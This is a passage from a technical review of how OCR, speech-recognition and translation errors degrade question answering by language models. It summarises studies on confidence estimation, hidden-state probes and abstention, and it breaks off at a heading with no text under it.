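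They created the semantic noise by damaging page images with effects such as watermarks and thickened or thinned strokes, then running three OCR systems on them. One annotator adjusted the damage until another could no longer tell the altered pages from naturally damaged ones. For formatting noise, they used rules to edit the markup of the corrected text. Because edit distance had proved unreliable, they measured severity as the share of questions whose supporting passage had changed noticeably.

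Semantic noise was far more harmful than formatting noise. When it affected more than 60% of the questions, the scores of most retrievers and models fell by almost half. A dense retriever, which compares meanings, was no more resistant than one that matches keywords. Formatting noise hardly affected plain-text questions. On questions about tables, formulas and charts, it lowered retrieval scores by at most 12.7% and generation scores by at most 9.1%.

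Model size also helped more with formatting noise than with semantic noise, where OCR misreads the text. The researchers counted how often a model answered correctly even though OCR noise had altered the evidence. This share was 9.4 percentage points higher for Qwen2-72B than for Qwen2-7B under severe formatting noise, but only 3.5 points higher under severe semantic noise. This fits the argument from lost evidence, since a better model can ignore stray markup but can only guess at a figure that is missing from the text.

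The effect on confidence probably depends on which step fails. If the retriever misses the right passage, the model receives text that may not address the question, and a well-behaved model can report that it found no answer. If the retriever finds the right passage but the passage contains an error that isn't noticeable, the model receives what looks like a clear answer. Some retrieval failures have the same effect, for example when the retriever returns last year's version of the same report. OHRBench scores only accuracy, so it can't show how often each case occurs.

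### Searching the images instead

A retriever can also search page images without any OCR. In *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025), Most, Winjum and colleagues compared this approach with OCR-based retrieval on 4,196 documents from the US Department of Energy. Two annotators sorted the documents into four levels of quality, from digital originals to almost illegible scans. The image-based retriever was ColQwen2. The OCR pipelines converted the pages to text with either Llama 3.2 90B or Nougat, an OCR model for academic papers, and then searched the text.

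Across all 41,956 questions, the right document was among the top five results 35.5% of the time for ColQwen2, 37.7% for the OCR pipeline using Nougat and 63.6% for the one using Llama, the stronger recognizer. On the worst scans, where OCR should be weakest, the Llama pipeline still led ColQwen2, 59.3% to 31.1%.

The result was the opposite on DocVQA, a set of clean pages, where ColQwen2 found the right document 66.7% of the time, compared with 40.6% for both OCR pipelines. ColQwen2 had trained on this kind of question, which apparently mattered more than whether the retriever used OCR.

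The model that wrote the answers always worked from OCR text, so the study doesn't compare direct models with cascades. On ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap with a reference answer, the OCR pipeline scored somewhat higher (0.236) than the other pipeline (0.190). Neither pipeline's score fell steadily as the scans got worse.

That stability may be misleading, because Most et al. generated the questions and reference answers with Llama 3.3 70B, which takes only text. The reference answers probably came from extracted text that already contained misreadings. If so, an answer that repeated a misreading would count as right. Using a text-only model could also have favoured the OCR pipelines in the search test.

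### Why accuracy does not give the rate of confident errors

These three studies show that OCR errors make answers worse. They don't report the rate of confident errors, which can't be worked out from the accuracy loss.

Llama 3.3 70B's Contains score on the English historical texts fell from 63.9 to 50.4. If the score is read as the share of right answers, wrong answers rose from 36 to 50 per 100 questions. If the model had low confidence in all 14 additional wrong answers, a confidence threshold would reject them, and the rate of confident errors would stay the same. If the model was as confident in those 14 as in its right answers, most of them would pass the threshold.

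The truth is probably somewhere in between, since the raw text contains both garbled words and plausible misreadings. Accuracy figures can't show how the 14 divide between the two. Because all six models have open weights, it would be fairly easy to test this by recording the token probabilities for each answer and comparing them between the raw and corrected versions of each text.

### Confidence in models that see the image

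Direct models have a better chance of noticing a bad scan, because the blur or stain is part of their input. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models' confidence reflects such damage, using two open-weight vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

The four benchmarks contain questions about text in images or video. OCRBench v2 covers many reading tasks, including some on documents. SEED-Bench-2-Plus uses charts, maps and web pages. HierText consists of photographs and documents, with questions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and checked by people. EgoTextVQA uses first-person video of driving and housework. Only part of this material resembles archival documents, but misreading a small or blurred number is a problem in all of it.

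The researchers compared eight existing ways to decide when a model should abstain. Three use the usual sources of confidence: token probability, a stated rating from 1 to 5, and self-consistency, which is agreement between sampled answers. To measure self-consistency, they sampled five answers and compared them character by character, because a measure of similarity in meaning would score "50 mph" and "60 mph" as nearly the same. For a fourth method, they told the model to answer "I don't know" when unsure.

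Two more methods trained the model, one to judge whether an answer was right and the other to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers. The last two used the model's internal values, either the amount of attention on the image or the similarity between its representations of the image and the answer.

Their own method, latent representation probing, also looks inside the model but trains a small classifier to interpret what is there. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. For an answer of $m$ tokens, the method averages the hidden states at layer $\ell$:

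$$\bar{h}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j^{(\ell)}.$$

The researchers then train a separate classifier for each layer, on examples with known answers, to predict from $\bar{h}^{(\ell)}$ whether the answer is right. They keep the five layers that do best on held-out data, and the system answers if at least three of the five classifiers predict that the answer is right. They also tried single classifiers that combine all layers, and classifiers that use attention weights, which measure how strongly the answer tokens draw on each part of the input. The best attention-based classifier used only attention to the image.

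The main score is abstention accuracy, the share of cases in which the system answered and was right or abstained when it would have been wrong. But the published figures also contain enough information to calculate the rate of confident errors. Let $C$ be coverage and $R$ selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers. The study reports $1-R$ and a score called effective reliability, which is the share of accepted right answers minus the share of accepted wrong ones:

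$$\mathrm{ER} = C(1-R) - CR = C(1-2R).$$

Coverage, $C$, is ER divided by $1-2R$, and the rate of confident errors over all questions is $C \times R$. The table lists both for OCRBench v2. The benchmark awards partial credit, so a half-right answer counts as half an error.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL: coverage | Qwen2.5-VL: confident errors | Gemma 3: coverage | Gemma 3: confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
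| Token probability | 23% | 6% | 45% | 18% |
| Stated confidence | 29% | 13% | 93% | 55% |
| Self-consistency | 16% | 2% | 31% | 9% |
| Trained judge | 41% | 10% | 24% | 4% |
| Hidden-state probes | 41% | 9% | 35% | 7% |

Without a filter, Qwen would have got about 56% of the questions wrong and Gemma about 60%. Stated confidence was nearly useless for filtering Gemma's answers, because the system accepted almost all of them. The instruction to answer "I don't know" did no better. Qwen still answered almost every question, and Gemma declined only about 6%.

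For Gemma, the probes were clearly better than token probability and self-consistency when coverage and errors are considered together. For Qwen, the choice depends on the application. Self-consistency let through far fewer errors but answered only 16% of the questions. The probes answered 41%, and 22% of those answers were wrong, an error rate that might be acceptable for searching an archive but is too high for accounting.

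Averaged over the four benchmarks, the probes had an abstention accuracy of 75.0% for Qwen and 72.7% for Gemma. Token probability scored 66.9% and 66.0% respectively, stated confidence 60.4% and 45.5%, and self-consistency 64.6% and 71.4%. Yao and colleagues report a relative gain of 7.6% over the best existing method, but the averages in their results table show a gain of about 6%, or 4 percentage points, over the trained judge.

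Abstention accuracy can also overstate the quality of a system that hardly ever answers. On the video benchmark, the trained judge scored 63.4% with Qwen by abstaining on almost every question, because Qwen would have answered about that share of them incorrectly.

A bigger problem in practice is that the probes don't transfer well. Qwen's probes trained on SEED-Bench-2-Plus had an abstention accuracy of 76.3% on that benchmark but averaged 53.7% on the other three. Self-consistency, with its threshold set on the same data, averaged 68.0%. When trained on the more varied OCRBench v2, Qwen's probes averaged 66.8% on the other benchmarks, ahead of self-consistency at 63.1%, though Gemma's probes remained slightly behind self-consistency. An organization with an unusual archive would probably need labelled examples from that archive.

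The researchers also tested the probes on versions of HierText altered by masking text, blurring it, asking about text that wasn't there, or putting a phrase such as "I'm not sure" before the answer. Abstention accuracy averaged 82.5%, which they take as evidence that the probes detect uncertainty in general. That may be right, but models get most questions about masked text wrong, so a probe that mostly abstained would also score well on that version.

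In three of the four benchmarks, the most informative layers were in the middle of the model, around layers 15 to 20 in Qwen and 20 to 30 in Gemma. Accuracy fell toward the final layers, which produce the answer and its probabilities. A direct model can therefore hold useful information about a doubtful reading that its token probabilities reflect poorly. A text model in a cascade lacks this information when nothing in the text reveals the error.

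### Training a model to leave gaps

A model can leave out the characters it can't read instead of estimating confidence in a whole answer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this in *Seeing is Believing?*. Their benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 test questions about documents such as identity cards, receipts and invoices. The paper also mentions prescriptions, but doesn't give separate results for them. The researchers used existing document images and made-up identity cards, then blurred or covered some of the characters in the answers.

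The model is trained to copy clear characters, to give damaged characters that a person could still recognize but mark them as damaged, and to leave a space for characters that nobody could recognize. In one example, the word is "Beautiful", with the "e" partly covered and the "ti" completely hidden. The correct output has a gap in place of the "ti", even though any reader could guess it. This matters for identity numbers, where a guess would be worthless, though it seems fussy for an ordinary word.

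The model first learned from worked examples that included written reasoning. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to the same question, a formula scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The formula is a weighted sum,

$$r = c_1 s_{\text{unclear}} + c_2 s_{\text{clear}} + c_3 s_{\text{final}},$$

where each $s$ compares part of the response with the correct one. It equals one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string. The three parts are the damaged characters, the clear characters and the final answer. When the researchers rewarded only the clear characters, the score on damaged ones was 44.2, compared with 61.3 for the full formula.

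The trained model averaged 58.1 out of 100 on the benchmark, compared with 30.2 for GPT-4o, 35.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 28-point lead over GPT-4o is the paper's main result. Most of the improvement came from the worked examples, which brought the model's average to 52.2 before reinforcement learning. Its score before any training is less certain, because the results table lists identical figures, averaging 21.5, for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models.

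The gap probably overstates the difference in how often the models invent text. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on the clear characters, compared with 55.5 for the trained model, although it can read clear text. Both models scored 180 on ordinary questions about text in photographs, from an older version of OCRBench, and on documents GPT-4o scored 167 and the trained model 179. Unlike GPT-4o, the trained model had practised sorting characters into clear and damaged ones, so some of the 28-point gap must come from familiarity with the task.

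The benchmark also doesn't measure confidence or how often the model makes confident errors. Its score for damaged characters combines those the model should read with those it should leave blank, so it doesn't show how often the model filled in a hidden character. But the approach addresses the cause of silent errors. If a recognizer in a cascade left a gap in a number, the answering model would have a sign that something was missing.

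These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may read damaged pages much better but may still guess. Most of the newer vision-language models that Gardella and colleagues tested invented text even when told not to, and Yao and colleagues' instruction to answer "I don't know" had little effect. An application therefore probably can't rely on the prompt alone to make a model leave gaps.

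## Answers to spoken questions and from speech transcripts

In a voice application, the speech recognizer can get the user's question wrong, and the language model may then give a good answer to a question the user never asked. OCR errors in a scanned letter, by contrast, don't affect a typed question about it. A transcript can also be the source of the answer, as when a model answers questions about a recorded meeting. Most of the research is on spoken questions and measures only accuracy. As with scans, the figures on confidence come from direct models.

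### The same questions spoken, translated and typed

In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) tested how much accuracy a question-answering system loses when questions are entered through speech recognition, machine translation or a keyboard. They used 1,190 English questions about Wikipedia passages and left the passages unchanged. For each input method, they made a synthetic version of the questions, with errors that software could produce in bulk, and a natural version closer to real use.

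For synthetic speech, a text-to-speech program read the questions aloud and Google's recognizer transcribed them. For natural speech, three people read the questions instead. The synthetic translations went from English to German and back, while for the natural ones, Google Translate turned professional translations in ten languages back into English. For synthetic typing errors, a program replaced a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard in about a quarter of the words. For natural errors, three people retyped the questions without seeing what they typed.

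The table gives F1 scores for BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of that period that answer by picking a phrase from the passage. It gives no WER for translations, where the measure means little.

| Version of the questions | WER | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Speech, synthetic voice | 17% | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| Speech, human voices | 31% | 67.1 | 73.6 |
| Translation, English to German and back | – | 79.1 | 80.9 |
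| Translation, from professional German | – | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| Typing, simulated typos | 24% | 73.6 | 77.0 |
| Typing, human typos | 7% | 81.8 | 83.4 |

BERT lost 8 points with the synthetic voice and 18 with human voices, so testing only on synthetic speech would have missed more than half of the loss. Simulated typos caused a larger loss than real ones, but only because the researchers had made them much more frequent.

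Part of the speech loss came from the recognizer leaving out punctuation rather than getting words wrong. Adding a question mark to the end of each transcript recovered 6.5 of the 18 points BERT lost. A missing question mark probably affects a modern chat model much less, so these losses are a poor guide to the size of the problem today. BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same on the original questions, but RoBERTa lost only 11 points on human speech, so accuracy on clean text didn't predict robustness.

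The kinds of error probably remain more relevant than the scores. Ravichander and colleagues looked at 50 questions that BERT answered correctly when they were typed and incorrectly when they were spoken. The transcript was meaningless in 28% of them, contained an invented name in 12%, and was missing a name in 10%. One question was "How many Panthers defense players were selected for the Pro Bowl?" Google's recognizer transcribed it as "how many Santa's defense players selected for the Pro Bowl", which is odd but still reads as a question. Kaldi, an older recognizer with a fixed vocabulary, produced "how many friends tons of defence UNK for the UNK", where UNK stands for a word outside its vocabulary.

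The Kaldi transcript is obviously unusable. On the human recordings, BERT scored 43.6 with Kaldi's transcripts and 67.1 with Google's, so Google's recognizer was the better choice for a system that always answers. But Kaldi's errors would be easier to detect, which would help a system that could decline to answer or ask the user to repeat the question.

The effect of translation on accuracy depended heavily on the language. BERT's F1 fell by 6% for questions translated from German and by 16% for those from Thai. The researchers also examined 100 questions translated from Hindi that BERT got wrong after answering the English originals correctly. Thirty were good paraphrases, so the translation wasn't at fault. In 31 the translation had changed the type of question, and in 10 it had swapped the roles in the sentence. For example, "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" became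 "Which earlier market replaced Granger's market?", which is grammatical but reverses the question. Only 12 of the 100 were ungrammatical or meaningless.

Retraining BERT on questions with synthetic speech errors raised its score on human speech from 67.1 to 75.9 and lowered its score on clean questions by less than a point. Part of that gain came from the model adapting to missing punctuation. The study measured only accuracy, and the models had no way to decline a question, so it gives no evidence about confidence.

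### Korean questions in background noise

*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) reports a similar test with chat models. The researchers took 1,500 questions from a Korean reading test, had a text-to-speech program read them in a single voice, and added recorded noise at seven levels. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the questions. Four open-weight models (Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 32B, SOLAR 10.7B and EXAONE 3.5 32B) then answered from the transcript and the correct text of the passage.

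The noise level is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise. At 0 dB they are equal. Each 10 dB increase multiplies the ratio by ten, so at +20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

In the table, "F1 kept" is a model's F1 as a share of its F1 on the typed question, with the range across the four models. The last two columns give exact match (the share of answers identical to the reference) for the Qwen2.5 7B cascade and Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a direct model.

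| Question | CER | F1 kept, four models | Exact match, cascade | Exact match, direct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | – | 100% | 0.729 | – |
| Spoken, no noise | 3% | 98–99% | 0.723 | 0.761 |
| +20 dB | 3% | 99% | 0.723 | 0.762 |
| +10 dB | 5% | 98–99% | 0.715 | 0.765 |
| +5 dB | 7% | 96–97% | 0.705 | 0.751 |
| 0 dB | 11% | 93–94% | 0.678 | 0.725 |
| −5 dB | 26% | 81–84% | 0.590 | 0.652 |
| −10 dB | 50% | 63–71% | 0.456 | 0.555 |

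Light noise did almost no harm. At −10 dB the models kept about 67% of their F1 on average, and stronger models didn't keep more. SOLAR, the weakest of the four on typed questions, kept the largest share (71%). Jung and Choi conclude that the loss comes mainly from information missing from the transcript, which a better language model can't recover. The shares at −10 dB are consistent with this, although they aren't identical.

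The models kept two-thirds of their score with half the characters wrong, probably in large part because they had the passage. It contains only a few names and places that could answer a question, so a model can often pick the right one from a fragment. A voice assistant answering a question with no passage attached wouldn't have this help. The study also left out questions containing digits, because a text-to-speech program can read them in more than one way, so it doesn't test misrecognized dates or amounts in the question.

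The paper illustrates the problem with a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty, which the recognizer changed to the "first dynasty". "Qing" is one syllable in Korean, written as one character, so a small error can turn the name into an ordinary word. The new question is fluent, and nothing in it looks like an error. The model could still detect a mismatch, because the passage is about the Qing calendar. If the application had used the misrecognized question to search for a passage, it might have found one about another dynasty, and the model would then have had no sign of the error.

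To measure the harm from such small errors, Jung and Choi collected 1,206 cases in which the transcript differed from the question by exactly one character. Qwen2.5 7B had an exact match of 0.534 and an F1 of 0.647 on them, well below its 0.729 and 0.819 on all the typed questions. But they don't report how the model did on the typed versions of those 1,206 questions, which may be harder to begin with, for example because they contain rare names. One reason to suspect this is that 0.534 is also lower than the model's average at −5 dB, where a quarter of the characters were wrong. Single-character errors can clearly change a question, but how much they lower scores on average is unknown.

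They also sorted these errors into 1,056 in content words and 150 in particles, the short endings that mark a word's role in a Korean sentence. Exact match was 0.532 for content words and 0.553 for particles. With only 150 particle cases, a difference this small could easily be chance.

### A warning in the prompt

Jung and Choi tried a simple remedy. They added a sentence to the prompt that described the question as speech recognition output that might contain errors, and asked the model to infer the original intent. Averaged over the seven noise levels, exact match rose by 0.6 points for Qwen2.5 32B but fell by 0.3 for EXAONE, 0.7 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.5 for SOLAR.

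The warning probably didn't help because it was the same for every question, so it gave the model no information about which transcripts or words might be wrong. Four of the seven noise levels also produced few errors, so the model had little to repair and could "correct" a question that was already right.

The warning asked the model for a better guess. The study didn't test a prompt that asked it to decline doubtful questions or report lower confidence in them, which might have had a different effect. The study also measured only accuracy. At −10 dB, Qwen2.5 7B got 27 more questions wrong out of every 100 than it did with typed text, but nobody has measured how confident it was in those answers. There seems to be no published study, with either synthesized or real speech, that gives a text model the typed and recognized versions of the same questions and compares its confidence in the answers.

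### Errors in stored transcripts and live services

Two papers on practical systems describe the same risk. *REMORA* (2026) presents a voice assistant that stores what people say and later answers questions from those records. In its noise tests, the word error rate nearly doubled across a 15 dB range, but deletions stayed below 0.27%. Almost all the added errors replaced a right word with a wrong one, though the counts don't show how many were silent.

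The assistant cites a stored record for each answer, but a user can't tell from the citation whether the record matches what the speaker said. REMORA keeps the verbatim segment beside its summary so that a user can check the summary. If the segment comes from the same recognizer, it contains the same recognition errors, so keeping the recording would be safer.

*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) describes an advice service for farmers that passes every transcript to the language model, however garbled, with no step that rejects a transcript or asks the farmer to repeat the question. The paper also gives a reason not to choose a recognizer by WER. On a Hindi benchmark, the system with the best WER ranked fifth on a version of WER designed to reflect errors in farming terms, and the system that ranked first on that version was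 third on ordinary WER.

Filtering by the recognizer's own confidence score would catch some errors, but *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) found that others receive high confidence when the audio is noisy. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that in some voice interfaces, an AI transcription model may rewrite what the user said. The language model then receives a tidied version instead of a transcript, which could hide errors.

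### Direct models in noise

In the Korean test, the direct model Qwen2.5-Omni 7B beat the cascade at every noise level, by an average of 0.055 in exact match. The comparison is fairly well matched because the direct model's language component is based on Qwen2.5 7B, which the cascade also used.

Part of the gain apparently comes from the direct model being better at this reading task, rather than from avoiding transcription errors. It scored 0.761 on clean audio, while the text model scored 0.729 on the typed questions, which have no transcription errors. A fairer comparison is how much each system lost as the noise increased. Between clean audio and −10 dB, the cascade kept 64% of its F1 and the direct model kept 74%. So direct audio did help in heavy noise, but this result covers only one model in one language with one synthetic voice.

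Billa got the opposite result in English. With a babble of other voices at 0 dB, a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across tasks such as sorting news stories and judging film reviews. The direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on the film reviews and on common-sense questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than the cascade on clean film reviews, but with the noise it fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, well behind the cascade. *VoiceBench* (2024) also found cascades more robust than direct models when speakers mispronounced words, made grammatical mistakes or corrected themselves mid-sentence.

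The studies use different languages, noise, tasks and models, so it is hard to say why their results conflict. Whisper is probably stronger in English than in Korean, which would favour the cascade in Billa's tests. Qwen2.5-Omni is also newer than Qwen2-Audio, one of the direct models Billa tested. Neither design seems safer in general, so anyone choosing between them should test both in the noise they expect.

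Direct models can also make the same mistakes as a cascade. Billa examined two of them and found the words of the transcript forming in their intermediate layers. In one question about a person at a subway, the word "mountie" was the clue to the right answer, Toronto. Both the direct model Ultravox and a cascade built on the same language model misrecognized it as "Amante" and answered New York. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a different kind of error, in which a direct model correctly identified what the speaker wanted to do but recorded the music genre as "rock" when the speaker had said "rap". The user of a direct model may have even less chance of noticing such an error because there is no transcript to check.

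### How well confidence finds errors in audio models

Two studies from 2026 tested whether the confidence of direct audio models separates right answers from wrong ones. In both, the question is typed and the recording contains the evidence. The recordings include speech, music and everyday sounds, so only some of them resemble spoken documents.

Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, compared five measures on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni and on Audio Flamingo 3. Two of the measures use the probabilities of whole sampled answers, with or without a correction for length. Two others, called semantic entropy and discrete semantic entropy, sample ten answers, group those with the same meaning or the same chosen option, and measure how spread out the groups are:

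$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j.$$

In the discrete version, $p_j$ is the share of samples in group $j$. Suppose the question is which city a caller mentioned. If all ten sampled answers are Boston, the entropy is 0. If seven are Boston, two Austin and one Houston, it is 0.80. The fifth measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the recording supports its answer.

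On four general benchmarks, the entropy measures and P(True) did clearly better than the probabilities of whole answers. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B on the MMAU benchmark, discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85, P(True) 0.82, and the two probability measures 0.64 and 0.69. The scores were lower on MMAR, which requires several steps of reasoning, at 0.69, 0.70, 0.59 and 0.62 in the same order.

Kuan and colleagues also split two of the benchmarks into perception questions, about what is in the recording, and reasoning questions, which also require inference. On MMSU, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72 for perception questions and 0.75 to 0.82 for reasoning questions. So agreement between samples was worse at detecting perception errors, the kind most like transcription errors. The gap was smaller on the other benchmark, MMAR.

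Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, tested more measures on four models, including Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, and got a different ranking. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the first token was the best measure overall, with an average AUROC of 0.740, against 0.708 for discrete semantic entropy. It also takes much less computation because it needs no extra samples.

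The studies probably disagree mostly because they counted different things as token probability. Grace and Wang told the models to give the letter of their chosen option first, so the first token was the answer. Kuan and colleagues used the probability of all the tokens in each sampled response, which also depends on how the response is worded. The studies roughly agree on discrete semantic entropy, the measure they share.

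The studies disagree about how well a model can judge its own answers. On MMAU with Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the self-check P(True) had an AUROC of 0.82 in Kuan and colleagues' test, while Grace and Wang got 0.58 with a self-check they describe as following that work. A second self-check, which asked whether the audio supported the answer, had an AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Omni on a benchmark that includes unanswerable questions. On the same benchmark it was 0.27 for Phi-4-multimodal, meaning that the model usually rated its wrong answers above its right ones. Self-check results seem to depend too much on the model and the test to be used without checking them first.

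Grace and Wang then removed the answer options from four of the benchmarks, which is closer to how people use these systems. Average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. The best measures, semantic entropy and the entropy of the most uncertain token in the answer, had AUROCs of about 0.70. Measures based on the first token did worse here because that token is often just the start of a sentence.

Neither study reports calibration error, and AUROC measures only ranking, so these figures don't measure how often the models make confident errors. Kuan and colleagues also report accuracy averaged over increasing levels of rejection, with the least certain answers rejected first. By this measure, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B scored 90% on MMAU, compared with 71% when it answered everything, and 74% on MMAR, compared with 58%.

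Low confidence can also trigger a second attempt instead of a refusal. Kuan and colleagues had the models describe the audio and reason step by step when they were uncertain. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, this raised accuracy on MMAU from 71% to 76% but did not improve it on MMAR, where step-by-step reasoning made the answers worse. Grace and Wang instead gave the models their own uncertainty scores and asked them to revise their answers, which lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points.

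### Confidence without the audio

If a direct model's confidence reflects the recording's content, it should fall sharply when the recording is removed. Grace and Wang tested this on multiple-choice items by removing either the audio or the question and keeping the answer options. The table gives averages over their four models and five benchmarks.

| | Everything present | Question removed | Audio removed |
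|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.7% | 54.2% | 39.9% |
| Entropy of ten sampled answers | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| AUROC, first-token probability | 0.740 | 0.730 | 0.632 |
| AUROC, entropy of ten samples | 0.708 | 0.698 | 0.614 |

Removing the question changed little, probably because options like "a dog barking" and "a car horn" make the question easy to guess. Removing the audio made the models less certain, so their confidence depends to some extent on the recording. But entropy rose only modestly even though the models had lost all of their evidence, and confidence became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. Confidence is therefore least useful for filtering out wrong answers when the input is poor, which is when filtering is most needed.

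*AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour instead of scores, by replacing the whole recording with silence and counting how often models still chose an answer. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 100% of the questions on all three benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Omni answered between 36% and 73%, and the newer Qwen3-Omni between 17% and 39%. Telling the models to decline when the evidence was insufficient made almost no difference to Audio Flamingo 3 or Qwen3-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni answered fewer questions with silent recordings after this instruction, but it also declined up to a third of the questions with clean audio.

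Training worked much better than instructions. Mousavi and colleagues left the models unchanged but trained eight vectors, which they inserted between the audio and the question. With these, the models answered at most 6.7% of the questions about silence and declined at most 0.3% of those with clean audio. The training included silence, so the result shows that models can learn to decline in a case they were trained on, but doesn't establish that they can recognize missing evidence in general. However, *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model* (2025) reports that a model trained to say "I don't know" about one kind of audio, such as music, also does so more reliably with other kinds.

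In another *AnchorPrompt* test, the researchers put a false sentence before the question, such as a claim that the recording was believed to contain a crow. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 68% to 8%, and Qwen3-Omni's from 73% to 37%. This suggests a risk for systems that give a model both a recording and its transcript. The transcript would usually help because, unlike these sentences, it is mostly right, but where it is wrong, the model may follow it over the recording.

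### Real speech and questions with no answer

A misrecognized question often has no answer in the passage. If a model is asked how many of Santa's defense players went to the Pro Bowl, it won't find the answer in an article on the Super Bowl, and it should say so or ask for the question again. Tests with unanswerable questions are therefore a useful substitute for the missing comparison of typed and recognized questions.

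*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) compared a cascade with a direct speech model on this task. The cascade looked very safe on synthesized speech, with a hallucination rate of 2.5% and a needless refusal rate of 6.7%. But both systems failed on natural speech, even when instructed to abstain. The Korean results therefore also call for caution, since they rest entirely on a synthetic voice.

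The study also tested ways to predict which unanswerable questions the model would answer anyway. Uncertainty estimated by sampling several answers did no better than chance. A small classifier applied to the model's hidden states before the model produced any text could identify these questions, much as probes of hidden states detected doubtful readings in models that take images. The failure of sampling seems to conflict with the AUROCs of about 0.7 that Kuan and colleagues and Grace and Wang report, but those figures cover errors of every kind. A model that invents an answer to an unanswerable question may well give the same answer in every sample, in which case sampling would show little uncertainty.

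## Answers from translated text

Most language models can read many languages, so an application can usually give the model a foreign text without first translating it into English. Scans and recordings, by contrast, usually have to be transcribed. Whether translating is a good choice depends on three problems that studies of translated text often fail to separate.

Suppose a German email says that an appointment is at *halb drei*, which means half past two. A model with weak German might take this for half past three. A translation program might make the same mistake, and then even a model with perfect English would give the wrong time. Or the program might write "The appointment takes place at 14:30 o'clock", which is correct but odd. A model may handle such text better or worse than ordinary English.

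A model's weak German and a translator's mistake should affect the model's confidence differently. A model with weak German still has the words *halb drei* in its prompt, so its token probabilities can reflect some doubt about them. The translator's mistake is a silent error, so the model has no such reason for doubt.

In most studies, researchers translate English test questions into other languages and measure how well models answer them, which mainly tests skill in those languages. A cascade works in the opposite direction, with a program translating the user's text into English before the model reads it. The result depends on whether the benefit of reading English outweighs the translator's errors.

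### Test questions translated out of English

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, measured the accuracy and confidence of 25 decision models. These are language models fine-tuned to choose from a list of options and give each option a probability. Applications use them to route requests or block harmful messages, and act only if the probability passes a threshold. The 25 models came from the top of a public leaderboard, have 26 to 57 billion parameters, and are built on Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 or Qwen3.5.

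Each model answered 1,880 items in English and 23,746 matching items in 13 other languages. The tasks included subject knowledge, reading comprehension and detecting toxic text. Because the items match, a harder set of questions in one language can't explain a lower score there. The researchers measured growth in overconfidence as

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \Delta\mathrm{Conf} - \Delta\mathrm{Acc},$$

where both terms are changes from English. If accuracy falls by 8 points and confidence by 5, the gap is 3. The table gives averages over the 25 models for some of the languages. Its last column is the accuracy of accepted answers under a threshold that gives 95% in English.

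| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Gap | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 93.8% |
| Mean of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | 92.6% |

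Every model lost accuracy in every language, but confidence fell only about half as much. In English the models were overconfident by just 0.4 points on average, so most of the overconfidence in the other languages was not present in English.

The effect on accuracy and confidence varied by task. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by 9.8 points but confidence by only 4.0. On reasoning tasks both fell by 1.4 points, and on topic classification neither changed noticeably. A model can apparently recognize a text's topic in a language where it can't reliably judge what the text implies.

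An average gap of 1.6 points matters more when a confidence threshold determines which answers are accepted. In English, the models accepted 85% of items and got 5% of those wrong, or about 4 confident errors per 100 questions. At the same threshold in Tamil, they accepted 80% and got 10% of those wrong, or 8 per 100.

A higher threshold for Tamil would bring the error rate back down, but the models would accept fewer answers. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.889 to 0.867 on average and from 0.895 to 0.853 in Tamil. To keep accepted answers 95% accurate, the models could accept only 73% of items outside English, and only 60% in Tamil. Setting the threshold also requires a small number of labelled examples in each language. With 200 examples, accepted answers were 94.7% accurate on the remaining items.

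### Temperature scaling

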